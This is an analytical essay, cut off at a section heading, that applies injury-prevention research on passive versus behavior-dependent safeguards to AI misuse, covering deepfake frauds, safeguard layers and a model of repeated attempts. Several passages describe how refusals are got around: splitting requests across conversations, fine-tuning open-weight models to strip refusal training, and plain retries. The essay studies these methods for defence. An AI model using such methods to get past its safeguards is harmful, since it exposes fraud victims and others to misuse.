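# Passive versus behavior-dependent safeguards against AI misuse, in light of injury research

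## Passive and behavior-dependent protection, and the four places to control AI misuse

A seat belt protects a driver only if the driver fastens it, while an air bag inflates in a crash without the driver doing anything. Injury researchers have distinguished between these behavior-dependent and passive safeguards since the 1960s, and they have found that passive ones usually prevent more harm. It is still an open question whether this also holds for safeguards against the deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence (AI).

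In a fraud that came to light in Singapore in May 2026, scammers invited a victim to a fake Zoom meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. They had fabricated it partly with deepfake software, which uses AI to make realistic images, video or speech of real people. The victim lost at least S$4.9 million (Malay Mail, 2026). In *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the Singapore Police Force pointed out signs of the forgery: lips out of step with the speech, every voice coming through a single account, and a distorted background. Police advised the public to stay vigilant, check for such signs and ring a helpline when in doubt. Like a seat belt, this protection is behavior-dependent, because people have to remember it at the right moment. A video generator that refused to imitate a head of government, or a bank that held back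 a large first payment to an unfamiliar account, would provide passive protection, because the victim would not have to do anything.

No study appears to have tested the injury finding directly on AI misuse, so the evidence for or against it is indirect. It comes from injury studies, a formal model, natural experiments on people who intended harm, laboratory tests, measurements of services in use, case reports, field trials and audits.

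### What Baker and Haddon meant by passive protection

The distinction goes back to William Haddon, an American physician who applied epidemiology to road deaths. Haddon led the forerunners of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration from 1966 to 1969, according to an obituary in TIME, and then pressed for mandatory air bags as president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), he dated his first use of the words "active" and "passive" to the early 1960s.

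Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, defined passive protection as "measures that do not require individual cooperation in order to be effective". In their example, a city that purifies its water supply protects every household, including those that pay no attention, while a city that tells people to boil their water protects only the households that boil it. Injury researchers call the second kind active protection, though behavior-dependent protection is a plainer name.

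Haddon meant the two words as the ends of a scale, and many measures fall between them. A vaccine takes a visit to a clinic and then works for years without further thought, which is why Haddon preferred it to keeping children away from swimming pools during polio outbreaks. A smoke alarm needs no attention until its battery runs down. *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control* describes how fire-safety workers, who had once treated alarms as a complete solution, began teaching residents to test the batteries and tried to make testing easier, for instance for people without a stepladder.

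Haddon also found the distinction useful because it "forces an examination of who should do what". By 1980 the US government had spent more than twelve years in conflict over whether to make carmakers fit automatic crash protection. The companies held that safety was the private individual's responsibility. Haddon was a party to this dispute, and he describes the industry's motives as a campaigner would. But the dispute makes clear, as the definition may not, that drivers need to do nothing for an air bag to protect them because the manufacturer has to do a good deal.

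### Before, during and after the harm

Haddon also divided every injury into three phases. The pre-event phase covers whatever determines whether a person meets the hazard. In the event phase the hazard acts on the body, and in the post-event phase others try to limit the damage. For polio, Baker and Haddon put avoiding pools and crowds in the first phase, vaccination in the second, and treatment and rehabilitation in the third. For road crashes, examples are good brakes in the first phase, seat belts and air bags in the second, and ambulances and trauma surgery in the third. Haddon made a grid with the phases as rows and the person, the vehicle and the surroundings as columns. In *A life course approach to injury prevention*, the pre-crash row of such a grid has driver skill and speeding under the person, brakes under the vehicle, and speed limits under the surroundings, so the driver's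 behavior fills one of several cells.

AI-assisted fraud fits the same sequence. The Singapore Police Force described one case in *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). On 24 March 2025, a scammer posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp. A supposed lawyer then stressed confidentiality and had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. On 25 March, he joined a Zoom call in which the scammers used deepfakes to impersonate the chief executive and others. On 26 March, he sent more than US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to a local business account the scammers controlled, and they moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong.

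The pre-event phase of this fraud covers everything that put the false executives in front of the director. Safeguards could include AI software that refuses to imitate real people and checks that stop criminals from obtaining business accounts. The event phase is the two days from the call to the transfer. During that time the outcome depended on the director's judgment, and the promise of secrecy made it harder for him to consult a colleague. The police later advised companies to train their employees and to verify urgent payment orders through established channels, both of which depend on behavior. A bank's hold on the payment would have acted in the same phase without requiring the director to recognize the deception.

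The post-event phase went unusually well. On 27 March the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million, and the director realized what had happened. He alerted HSBC, which immediately notified the police. By the next day the Hong Kong police had withheld the money that was in Hong Kong, and the Singapore police had seized the rest. But the rescue began only after the victim noticed the fraud, and he might have noticed too late if the scammers had stopped at one payment.

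Passive and behavior-dependent measures can therefore occur in any phase. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) described a similar chain for AI, from the harmful use of a system to the initial harm and then its wider impact, and called the measures that interrupt it avoidance, defence and remedy. Their running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors deceptive messages to particular people, in this case to steal a company's sensitive files. Avoidance means keeping staff names and contact details out of reach. Defence means training employees, installing tools that warn them of suspect emails, and restricting the most sensitive files to very few people, who also need a colleague's approval for access. Remedy means planting false documents among the real ones, so that a thief gains less. Training works only if the employee is alert that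 day, whereas planted documents mislead the thief even if no one in the company has noticed the theft.

### Misuse, and the layers where safeguards can sit

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person, the misuser, who intends harm or knowingly breaks the rules for its use. Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 recorded incidents in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* and separated malicious misuse from what she called harm by design. In malicious misuse, only the user intends harm, as when 4chan members used ElevenLabs' voice generator to make hateful impersonations of celebrities in 2023. In harm by design, the developer intends it too, as with apps built to create sexual images of people without their consent. The difference matters for prevention because a developer who wants the harm will not install a safeguard against it. Hoffmann conceded that outsiders often cannot tell the two apart,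 because they cannot see which model is behind a harmful product.

Safeguards against misuse can sit in four layers.

The model layer consists of safeguards built into the trained model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Misusers have ways around refusals. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, gives the example of a user who wants to start a car without its key and splits the request into two innocent-looking questions about ignition switches, asked in separate conversations.

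The service that offers or distributes a model controls the hosting layer, which includes identity checks, bans and classifiers. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It sometimes blocks a legitimate request, such as a student's question about viruses. Engineers call this error a false positive.

The compute layer is below these and consists of controls on the chips and cloud capacity that people need to train or run models. A cloud provider can check who its customers are. Chips can also carry mechanisms that verify which computations run on them, although Bengio and colleagues noted that these mechanisms cannot detect every kind of threat and that some require specialized hardware.

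Downstream infrastructure means the systems outside AI that an attack must pass through, such as email, sign-in, payments and DNA synthesis (making genetic material to order). A DNA manufacturer can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI to design them. This layer has the longest history, but the same report found little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI-related harm.

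A misuser who has a copy of the model can remove or avoid some safeguards. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. One way to change the model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to alter its behavior. People fine-tune models for good reasons, such as serving a minority language or drafting legal documents, but the same technique can undo refusal training. A user who runs the model on a private machine also escapes the original developer's classifiers and bans. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) implied this in *International AI Safety Report* when they described such use as outside that developer's oversight and control.

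### Whose behavior a safeguard depends on

Baker and Haddon's definition concerns only the person a measure protects. With AI misuse, at least three parties matter. The potential victim may have to notice something or take a precaution. The misuser may comply with a safeguard or try to defeat it. Intermediaries are the firms and other bodies, such as an AI company, a cloud provider, a bank or a DNA manufacturer, that stand between the two and can apply a safeguard.

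Online sign-in shows how roles can change with the design. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person who signs in. A one-time code that the user types does not qualify, because a fraudster who lures the user to a false website can collect the code and relay it to the real site before it expires. A phishing-resistant method ties the secret cryptographically to the real site's address or to the particular connection, so whatever the false site receives is useless elsewhere. This holds however convincing the lure was, and whether or not an AI system wrote it. The service must have adopted the method, and the user may still have to press a button to confirm the sign-in. But the user no longer needs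 to spot the fake, which AI makes harder to do.

Purified water also depends on an intermediary, a diligent waterworks. But a city household gets its water from one supplier, whereas the finance director in Singapore could face the output of any model that a scammer managed to obtain. One careful developer can therefore do less for a victim as the number of developers grows. Bernardi and colleagues cited estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that two years later. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Developers also make different choices about safeguards. The French company Mistral released some models without them so that users could test and refine their own moderation.

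The table below applies the three questions to ten safeguards. The answers are based on how each safeguard is built and don't measure how often it succeeds.

| Safeguard | Must the victim act? | Can the misuser defeat it? | Must an intermediary act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model layer: refusal training | No | Yes, by disguising requests, or by fine-tuning an open-weight model | Yes, the developer, before release |
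| Model layer: removal of dangerous training data | No | Sometimes, by supplying the missing knowledge | Yes, the developer, before training |
| Hosting layer: usage policy | No | Yes, by ignoring it | Only to write it; enforcement takes other measures |
| Hosting layer: classifier on requests and answers | No | Sometimes, by disguising requests or moving to a model without one | Yes, the host, for as long as the service runs |
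| Hosting layer: account monitoring and bans | No | Sometimes, by splitting up tasks or opening a new account | Yes, the host, case by case |
| Compute layer: customer checks by cloud providers | No | Sometimes, with a false identity or a laxer provider | Yes, the cloud provider |
| Compute layer: monitoring built into chips | No | Sometimes, by using chips that lack it | Yes, the chipmaker and whoever checks the results |
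| Downstream: phishing-resistant sign-in | Only to enroll and confirm, not to spot the fake | Not by relaying the sign-in; other routes into the account may remain | Yes, the service that adopts it |
| Downstream: screening of DNA orders | No | Sometimes, by disguising an order or finding a manufacturer that does not screen | Yes, the manufacturer |
| Downstream: staff training against fake calls | Yes, on every call | Yes, with a better fake | Yes, the employer |

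The victim never has to act in the first three layers, so all seven safeguards there are passive by Baker and Haddon's definition. That includes the usage policy, even though it works only if the would-be misuser chooses to obey it. The water example does not show this kind of dependence on the misuser's behavior. The original distinction is useful downstream, where it separates staff training from phishing-resistant sign-in, but it cannot be used to rank a usage policy against a classifier. That ranking depends on what a determined misuser can do and how reliably the intermediary performs.

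### Mandatory, technical and tamper-resistant safeguards

A passive safeguard protects people without their help, but it need not be mandatory. Air bags worked this way in 1974, when General Motors and insurance companies were field-testing them and they were not yet standard equipment. Seat belts protect only the people who buckle them, even where the law requires their use. Much of AI safety is at a stage comparable to that of air bags in 1974. Bengio and colleagues described most efforts to manage AI risk as voluntary, so a classifier that protects the public without its cooperation may exist only because a company chose to run it, and the company may be free to switch it off.

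A technical safeguard can still depend on people's behavior. Carmakers added a buzzer and a warning light to 1972 models in the United States to remind people to fasten their belts. Baker and Haddon reported that the devices had no substantial effect on belt use and that most people found ways around them. A tool that flags a suspicious email has the same weakness, because it leaves the decision to the reader. Keeping a company's staff directory off the web involves hardly any technology, yet it gives employees some passive protection against tailored phishing.

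Tamper resistance is a separate property, the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model whose parameters one holds. Refusal training in an open-weight model is entirely passive for potential victims, but small teams can often remove it cheaply. A misuser who has downloaded a model has a strong motive to disable its refusals, whereas people in a car seldom have a motive to disable its air bags. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A developer who learns of such modifications can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

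## What injury studies found about automatic protection, laws and persuasion

In 1985 the US National Research Council published *Injury in America*, a survey of what researchers knew about injuries and their prevention. In the third chapter, "Prevention of Injury," the council ranked three strategies. Automatic (or passive) protection, such as sprinklers built into a house, came first. Laws that require people to change their behavior came second, and attempts to persuade them came last.

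The first of the council's two reasons is that fewer people comply when a measure demands more effort or demands it more often. The council used child poisoning as an example. Limiting each container to an amount that would not kill a child who swallowed all of it works best, because parents don't have to do anything. Child-resistant closures, the next most effective measure, had greatly reduced fatal poisonings, but people occasionally leave them off. Telling parents to lock the cabinet after every use works least well, and the council noted that precautions were rare even in homes where a child had already been poisoned.

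The other reason, which the council called fundamental, is that the people at highest risk are the hardest to influence. Teenagers wore seat belts much less often than adults, with or without a law. People who drove after losing their licenses were more likely than the average licensed driver to be in a fatal crash. Elderly pedestrians whom the police had admonished for jaywalking did it again just as often. A measure that half the population adopts may therefore prevent much less than half of the harm it would prevent if everyone adopted it.

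The council meant the ranking as a general finding and saw a place for all three strategies. For example, it cited a school program that had reduced pedestrian injuries among children. It also accepted that persuasion may be the only option where no one has developed a passive measure and a law would not work.

### Trials of persuasion

The best early test of persuasion used a community with two television cables. In *A controlled study of the effect of television messages on safety belt use*, Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974) showed professionally made seat belt messages on one cable but not the other, then compared belt use among drivers from the two sets of households. Both groups lived in the same place, with the same roads and police, so a difference in belt use could reasonably be attributed to the messages. They found no significant difference. Baker and Haddon pointed out that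 viewers had seen the messages many times and that the same campaign would have cost about $7 million nationally. Haddon co-wrote the study and preferred air bags, but the design left little room for that preference to affect the result.

*An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (Fleischer, 1972) concluded that a 1971 broadcast campaign also had little effect on belt use or on attitudes to it. The study drew on 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews. Stations ran the messages as public service announcements, which few people may have noticed. But repeated exposure did not help in the cable trial either, so low exposure is a less convincing explanation.

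More recent trials show better results for persuasion. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, recruited 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt and sent some of them automated text messages for six weeks. At the end, 41 percent of those who received the messages reported always wearing one, compared with 20 percent of the control group. The difference is large, but the data are self-reported, and most of those who received the messages still did not always wear a seat belt.

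A similar trial, *Impact of SMS Text Messaging Reminders on Helmet Use Among Motorcycle Drivers*, studied motorcycle taxi drivers in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. Helmet use rose from 53.1 to 63.8 percent in six weeks among those who received messages about what other drivers do. Messages that appealed to fear made little difference. Comparing three groups raises the odds of a chance finding, and the gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for this. Frequent personal messages may well work better than broadcasts, but neither trial followed people long enough to show that the habit lasts.

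### Buzzers, and cars that would not start

Carmakers also tried to change behavior through the car itself. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) let manufacturers equip 1972 models with either passive restraints or a buzzer and warning light, and nearly all chose the buzzer and light. This reminder ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted, but drivers could silence it by fastening the belt behind the seat or knotting it so that it stayed pulled out.

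Two early studies of the buzzer had different results. In an NHTSA-funded study of rental cars, people wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars without a reminder and on about half of trips in cars with one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied privately owned cars and found no significant effect. The board attributed the gap partly to tampering, since people seldom disable a device in a car they will return in a few days. A third of the renters said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. A trial among people with little reason to tamper can therefore overstate how well a safeguard will work in daily use, and the error may be even larger if users intend harm.

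NHTSA then required an interlock in 1974 models. The engine would not start unless the driver was seated and the front belts were either latched or pulled out by more than four inches. In a rental fleet, belts had been worn on 56 percent of trips with the interlock, only slightly more than with buzzers. The difference was large in private cars. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities found that 59 percent of drivers in 1974 models wore a belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models with buzzers. Among drivers of 1972 models, 25 percent wore one in cars with a buzzer and 23 percent in cars without. A separate NHTSA survey in 19 cities found that about 67 percent wore belts in interlock cars.

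Most of these gains disappeared as owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. In a later NHTSA survey, reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, 29.2 percent of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 21.1 percent in 1976 models that had never had an interlock.

By then Congress had forbidden NHTSA to require either interlocks or continuous buzzers. The agency instead required a light and a chime that stop after four to eight seconds, a rule still in force in 2004. When researchers tested this reminder on rental cars at the Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent with no reminder. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over measures that force people to act.

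The interlock offended the public without giving anyone passive protection, because people still had to buckle up, as with an ordinary belt, and were punished if they didn't. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the institute has since tested a version that keeps the car out of gear. It used 32 volunteers from Maryland whom police had recently cited for not wearing belts, and concluded that the interlock could increase belt use.

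### What laws added

Motorcycle helmet laws are the clearest example of a legal requirement working. The National Academies reported that about half of motorcyclists wore helmets where no law required them, and nearly all did where one existed. It thought laws worked best when the behavior was easy to observe, and police can easily see whether a rider is wearing a helmet.

Seat belt laws had a weaker but still substantial effect, which depended on how police could enforce them. In 2002, belt use was 80 percent in US states where officers could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. It was 69 percent in the other states, nearly all of which let officers issue a ticket only after stopping the driver for something else. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a review of car safety technology and legislation, cites a study which found that belt use rose by 14 percent after states switched to the stronger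 kind of law. This suggests that the difference between states is not only due to some having more cautious drivers. Penalties seem to matter as well. The Transportation Research Board cited state surveys in which belt use averaged six percentage points higher where fines and court costs totaled $30 or more.

In the 1970s, New York City's health department ran a program called Children Can't Fly to stop young children from falling out of apartment windows. It included a media campaign, home visits and free window guards for families in high-risk areas. Charlotte Spiegel and Francis Lindaman, who described the program in 1977, found that reported falls in the Bronx had dropped by half between 1973 and 1975. The city then required landlords to provide guards in apartments where young children lived. Once someone installs a guard, it protects children even when no adult is watching. Families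 received the advice and the guards together, so it is unclear how much of the drop in falls was due to each.

### The case of the seat belt

Seat belts, which people must choose to wear, have saved far more lives than air bags, which work automatically, so passive protection does not always prevent more harm. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated for NHTSA that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of these, or 54 percent, and frontal air bags for 42,856. Child seats, which also depend on someone using them properly, saved 9,891. The remaining 231,039 came from other built-in improvements. Among these, energy-absorbing steering columns, which few drivers can have known they had, saved 79,989 lives, nearly twice as many as air bags.

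The late arrival of air bags explains only part of this difference. By 2012, more than nine in ten cars and light trucks on the road had at least a driver's air bag. Yet NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that belts saved 13,941 lives in 2015, more than five times the 2,573 saved by frontal air bags.

The timing of the gains also fits poorly with a simple preference for passive measures. Kahane calculated how dangerous the average vehicle was in each year, leaving aside changes in roads, drivers and medicine. The risk fell gradually as new cars replaced old ones, except between 1984 and 1988, when it fell abruptly and the number of lives saved annually rose from 4,835 to 11,292. The cause was a wave of state laws, beginning with New York's in December 1984, that led millions of people to fasten belts their cars already had.

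The threat of mandatory passive protection helped bring about state seat belt laws. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the US secretary of transportation, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, but left open the possibility of dropping the requirement if state belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by April 1989. The industry formed Traffic Safety Now to lobby for such laws. The states missed the threshold, so the requirement stood, and Americans ended up with both air bags and belt laws.

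Kahane's division of the credit depends partly on the order in which he counted the technologies. He started with actual deaths in modern cars and worked backward, removing one technology at a time, newest first, and estimating how many more people would have died without it. In one of his examples, 1,000 drivers would die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns save 121 of them, which leaves 879. Belts prevent 42 percent of those deaths and save 369. Air bags prevent about 25 percent of the remaining 510 and save 129. Crediting air bags before belts, at the same percentages, would give air bags about 222 lives and belts 276. The total would not change and belts would still come first, but their lead would be much smaller, so the five-to-one ratio is a poor measure of how the two devices compare.

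### Effect as efficacy times coverage

The 1985 ranking and the record of the seat belt fit together once the two things that determine a safeguard's benefit are separated:

effect = efficacy × coverage

Efficacy is the share of harm a safeguard prevents in cases where it is present and working. Coverage is the share of relevant cases in which it is present and working, and the effect is the share of all harm that it prevents. A passive design usually raises coverage, because nobody has to remember to use it, but it does not in itself raise efficacy. According to Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection*, which discusses cars, a passive device's effectiveness in the field is the same as its effectiveness when used, unless someone disables it.

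It is hard to measure how well seat belts work because people who wear them also tend to drive more carefully and have milder crashes. NHTSA therefore compared two people in the same car, using crashes from 1977 to 1985 that killed the driver, the front passenger or both. When neither wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, a ratio of 0.98. When only the driver wore one, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, a ratio of 0.49. The crash was equally severe for both people in each car, so the drop from 0.98 to 0.49 suggests that the belt halved the driver's risk of death. After combining this result with the other possible pairings, NHTSA estimated a 48 percent reduction in risk, close enough to its earlier estimate of 45 percent that it kept the older number.

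The figure for automatic belts is lower. From 1987 many cars had a shoulder belt that moved into place when the door closed or the driver turned the key. People had to fasten the separate lap belt themselves, and many did not. NHTSA put the effectiveness of this arrangement at 32 percent, and use of the shoulder belt at around 84 percent for most of the 1990s. The table shows the product of the agency's effectiveness and use figures for front-seat occupants of cars.

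| Protection | Efficacy | Coverage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual lap and shoulder belt, 1984 | 45% | 14% | 6% |
| The same belt, 1987, after laws in 29 states | 45% | 42% | 19% |
| The same belt, 2012 | 45% | 86% | 39% |
| Automatic shoulder belt, most of the 1990s | 32% | 84% | 27% |

In 1984 the automatic belt was the weaker device but the better choice, because it would have prevented more than four times as many deaths as a manual belt that one driver in seven wore. The belt laws closed most of that gap within three years. The two designs prevent equal numbers of deaths when about 60 percent of people wear the manual belt, a level US surveys recorded in the mid-1990s. So the National Academies had good grounds for their ranking in 1985. By 2012 manual belts were clearly better than automatic ones because belt use had risen, not because of any new discovery about passive protection.

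Another type of automatic belt was designed to be passive, but people could turn it into a manual belt. It joined the lap and shoulder parts, hung from the door and wrapped around the occupant as the door shut. Its efficacy was 45 percent, the same as a manual belt's. It also had a buckle, and when the IIHS looked at 253 parked cars with such belts in 1987, people had unbuckled more than 99 percent of the belts and let them retract. After that, the belts had to be buckled by hand, and within a few years people used them at about the same rate as manual belts.

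High coverage also doesn't help if the device is ineffective. In the late 1960s, manufacturers fitted locks to the folding front seats of two-door cars to stop the seat backs from swinging forward in a crash. NHTSA compared injuries and deaths in two-door cars built just before and just after the change, using four-door cars of the same years, which had received every other improvement, as a control group. The locks made no measurable difference. Crash tests at 26.5 miles per hour indicated why, because in every test the weight of a dummy in the back seat either broke the lock or tore the front seat out of its track.

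The efficacy figure in the multiplication is an average over different kinds of cases. NHTSA estimated that seat belts prevent 74 percent of deaths in rollovers but only 10 percent when another vehicle hits the side where the person sits. If the mix of crashes changes, the average changes too.

Second, coverage has to be measured in the cases where protection is needed, but daytime roadside observers see mostly uneventful trips. In 2012, they found that 86 percent of front-seat occupants wore belts. NHTSA estimated that belts saved 12,386 lives that year and could have saved another 3,051 if everyone had worn one, which implies that people wore belts in only about 80 percent of the cases where a belt could have saved a life. Some of the gap arises because NHTSA's estimate includes back-seat passengers, who wear belts less often. The rest would be expected if the least cautious people crash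 most, and it helps explain the National Academies' finding that belt laws save fewer lives than the efficacy of belts would suggest.

The same arithmetic can apply to an AI safeguard. A classifier that blocks nearly all dangerous requests has little effect if few of the services that could answer them run it. However, no one directs crashes at unbelted drivers, while a person who intends harm may look for a service without a classifier. In that case, the share of ordinary users covered would overstate the protection.

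The formula also does not require a choice between devices. In Kahane's example, belts and air bags together prevent 57 percent of the deaths that the steering column does not, more than either would alone. The Institute of Medicine, in the prevention chapter of *Reducing the Burden of Injury* (1999), likewise found few cases in which passive protection was a clear alternative to behavior-dependent protection. It preferred motorcycle headlights that come on with the ignition to ones the rider must remember to turn on, but thought that most problems call for a combination.

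### Do people take more risks when they are safer?

Some economists have argued that safety devices save fewer lives than engineers predict because people respond by taking less care, an effect called risk compensation. Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in 1975, when he estimated that US car safety standards had not reduced road deaths. His figures over time suggested that fewer vehicle occupants but more pedestrians were dying, as one would expect if better-protected drivers drove more dangerously.

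W. Kip Viscusi applied a similar argument to safety caps in 1984. He found no fall in aspirin poisonings attributable to the caps, and suggested that they had made parents less careful. Some parents also left the bottles open because the caps were hard to remove. Open bottles reduce the caps' coverage, however, which would reduce the benefit even if parents were as careful as before.

The National Academies rejected Peltzman's argument about cars. They considered the evidence overwhelming that federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants, and said that careful studies that observed behavior directly had found no increase in risk-taking. This is stronger evidence that the standards helped occupants than that they did not harm other people, and Peltzman's concern was partly about pedestrians. Still, drivers would have to change their behavior a great deal to cancel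 out their own protection. If a belt cuts a driver's chance of dying in a given crash by 45 percent, that driver would need to have about 80 percent more crashes of the same severity to lose the whole benefit.

The Institute of Medicine took the middle position that risk compensation depends on whether people notice the protection. Drivers can feel better brakes or handling, and may respond by going faster or following more closely. They are unlikely to adjust to a change they don't notice, such as a stronger door latch, and most passive protection is of this kind. If this is right, risk compensation is a stronger objection to conspicuous safeguards than to hidden ones, which gives passive measures a further advantage that the formula does not include.

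### When air bags did the injuring

Passive protection can also cause harm, including to people who had no say in using it. Early air bags had to protect an unbelted adult dummy in a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a rigid barrier, so they inflated with enough force to kill a small child sitting close to them. Some children died this way in crashes they could otherwise have survived.

Some of the first remedies depended on behavior. NHTSA urged families to put children in the back seat. From 1995 it let manufacturers fit a switch to turn off the passenger air bag in pickup trucks and other vehicles with no suitable rear seat. From 1998, owners who had to carry people at high risk in the front could have a switch installed in any vehicle. The switch protects a child only if the driver remembers to use it, and an adult who sits there next has no air bag unless someone turns it back on.

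In 1997 the agency relaxed its crash test so that manufacturers could use gentler air bags. Between 2003 and 2006 it phased in designs that either stay folded or inflate with little force when a small child is in the seat. These designs restored passive protection by adjusting the air bag's response to the occupant. A safeguard that acts automatically on everyone has to work correctly for everyone, and engineers needed more than a decade of experience on the road to achieve that with air bags.

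### What each kind of study can establish

The trials of persuasion give the strongest evidence on whether a measure changed behavior, because they included a comparison group that went without it. They measured belt or helmet use rather than deaths, which are far too rare to study in a few hundred people. Using a trial to estimate lives saved therefore requires a figure from other research for how well belts or helmets prevent deaths.

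Before-and-after comparisons can cover deaths across a whole country, but other things change in the meantime. The belt laws of the mid-1980s coincided with national campaigns to promote belts. In the decade after 1965, when few cars had modern safety features, the death rate fell because highways became safer and the baby boomers aged past their most dangerous driving years. A control group, like the four-door cars in the study of seat locks, removes some of these influences. Repeating the comparison in different places also helps. NHTSA examined 11 countries and Canadian provinces that had passed belt laws, compared the fall in deaths with the rise in belt use, and calculated a belt efficacy of 47 percent. This nearly matches the estimate from comparing people within the same car, which is good evidence that both are roughly right.

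Modeled estimates such as the 613,501 lives saved address the question policymakers care about most, but errors in the underlying data carry over into them. Once belt laws took effect, survivors had a motive to tell the police they had been wearing a belt even if they had not. Because only survivors could misreport their belt use, belts suddenly appeared to prevent more than 60 percent of deaths, and NHTSA had to correct for the exaggeration.

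The model also compares the real world with a hypothetical one without the technology, in which Kahane assumed people would have driven just as much and in the same way. He acknowledged that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have stayed off the roads at the most dangerous hours.

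## A model of misuse, and the assumptions the injury finding rests on

The argument for applying the injury finding to AI misuse begins with compliance. The National Research Council's point that the people at highest risk are the hardest to influence applies especially strongly to rules against misuse. Students and office workers can obey an AI company's ban on fraud without changing what they do, but someone planning a fraud has little reason to respect it. The ban could therefore prevent almost no harm even if 99.9 percent of users complied.

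Government rules have the same weakness. In their Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that malicious people can ignore a requirement to hold a license for powerful AI. Rules still have some use. A usage policy gives a company grounds to close an account, and the threat of prosecution deters some people, but both effects depend on someone detecting the misuse.

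Safeguards that need the misuser's cooperation will therefore do badly. The studies that favor passive safeguards mostly concern accidents, so passive safeguards won't necessarily do well against misuse.

### What the injury finding assumes

The finding rests on five assumptions about the hazard, which are so natural for car crashes that researchers seldom had to state them:

- The hazard does not retry. If an air bag works, nobody repeats the crash in the hope that it will fail the next time.
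- It does not learn. Crashes do not get better at defeating air bags as more cars have them.
- It does not switch routes. Protecting people in one kind of crash does not cause more crashes of another kind.
- It cannot detach the safeguard. Only people can remove an air bag, and the people in the car seldom want to.
- It is harmful whatever the context. A crash sensor only has to measure how suddenly the car slows down, because drivers have no legitimate use for a violent collision.

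A misuser can break all five assumptions. How much this matters depends on the safeguard and on what the intermediary who runs it can do in response.

### Retries

Suppose a safeguard blocks each attempt with probability b, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Then

probability that the safeguard holds through n attempts = bⁿ

With b = 0.99, the safeguard has a 97 percent chance of stopping all of 3 attempts but only a 37 percent chance of stopping all of 100. An air bag that worked in 99 of 100 crashes would be very good, since few drivers ever need one twice, but a classifier with the same success rate will probably fail against someone who tries 100 times.

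Retrying a harmful request can work without any skill. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a language model received each of 50 harmful requests 100 times at an ordinary setting, with no special wording to get around its refusals. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42 percent of the requests. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request next time. The result doesn't give the failure rate of a single attempt, because some requests may have succeeded often and others never.

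Retries matter most if the people who persist also do the most damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 percent of misusers try 3 times and would cause 20 percent of the harm, while the other 5 percent try 100 times and would cause 80 percent. Suppose also that a misuser needs only one success to cause the harm.

| Blocked per attempt | Holds against 3 attempts | Holds against 100 attempts | Misusers stopped | Harm prevented |
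|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | almost never | 69% | 15% |
| 99% | 97% | 37% | 94% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% | 99% | 92% |

At 99 percent, the safeguard stops about 94 percent of misusers but prevents only about 49 percent of the harm. A company that judged the safeguard by the number of people it stopped would think it nearly twice as effective at preventing harm as it was. The two figures would be equal if harm were spread evenly among misusers. Nobody yet knows which assumption about the spread of harm is closer to the truth for most kinds of misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained of how little researchers know about how malicious people use AI.

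A host can reduce n as well as raise b. If it bans each user after ten blocked attempts, and banned users cannot return, the safeguard that blocks 99 percent of attempts stops the persistent group 90 percent of the time. The harm prevented rises from 49 to 92 percent, the same gain the host would get by cutting the classifier's misses to a tenth. Banks apply the same principle when they lock a card after a few wrong PINs. But legitimate users also send many requests. If the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, a customer who sends 10,000 will have about ten blocked and could lose the account.

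### The effort it takes to get through

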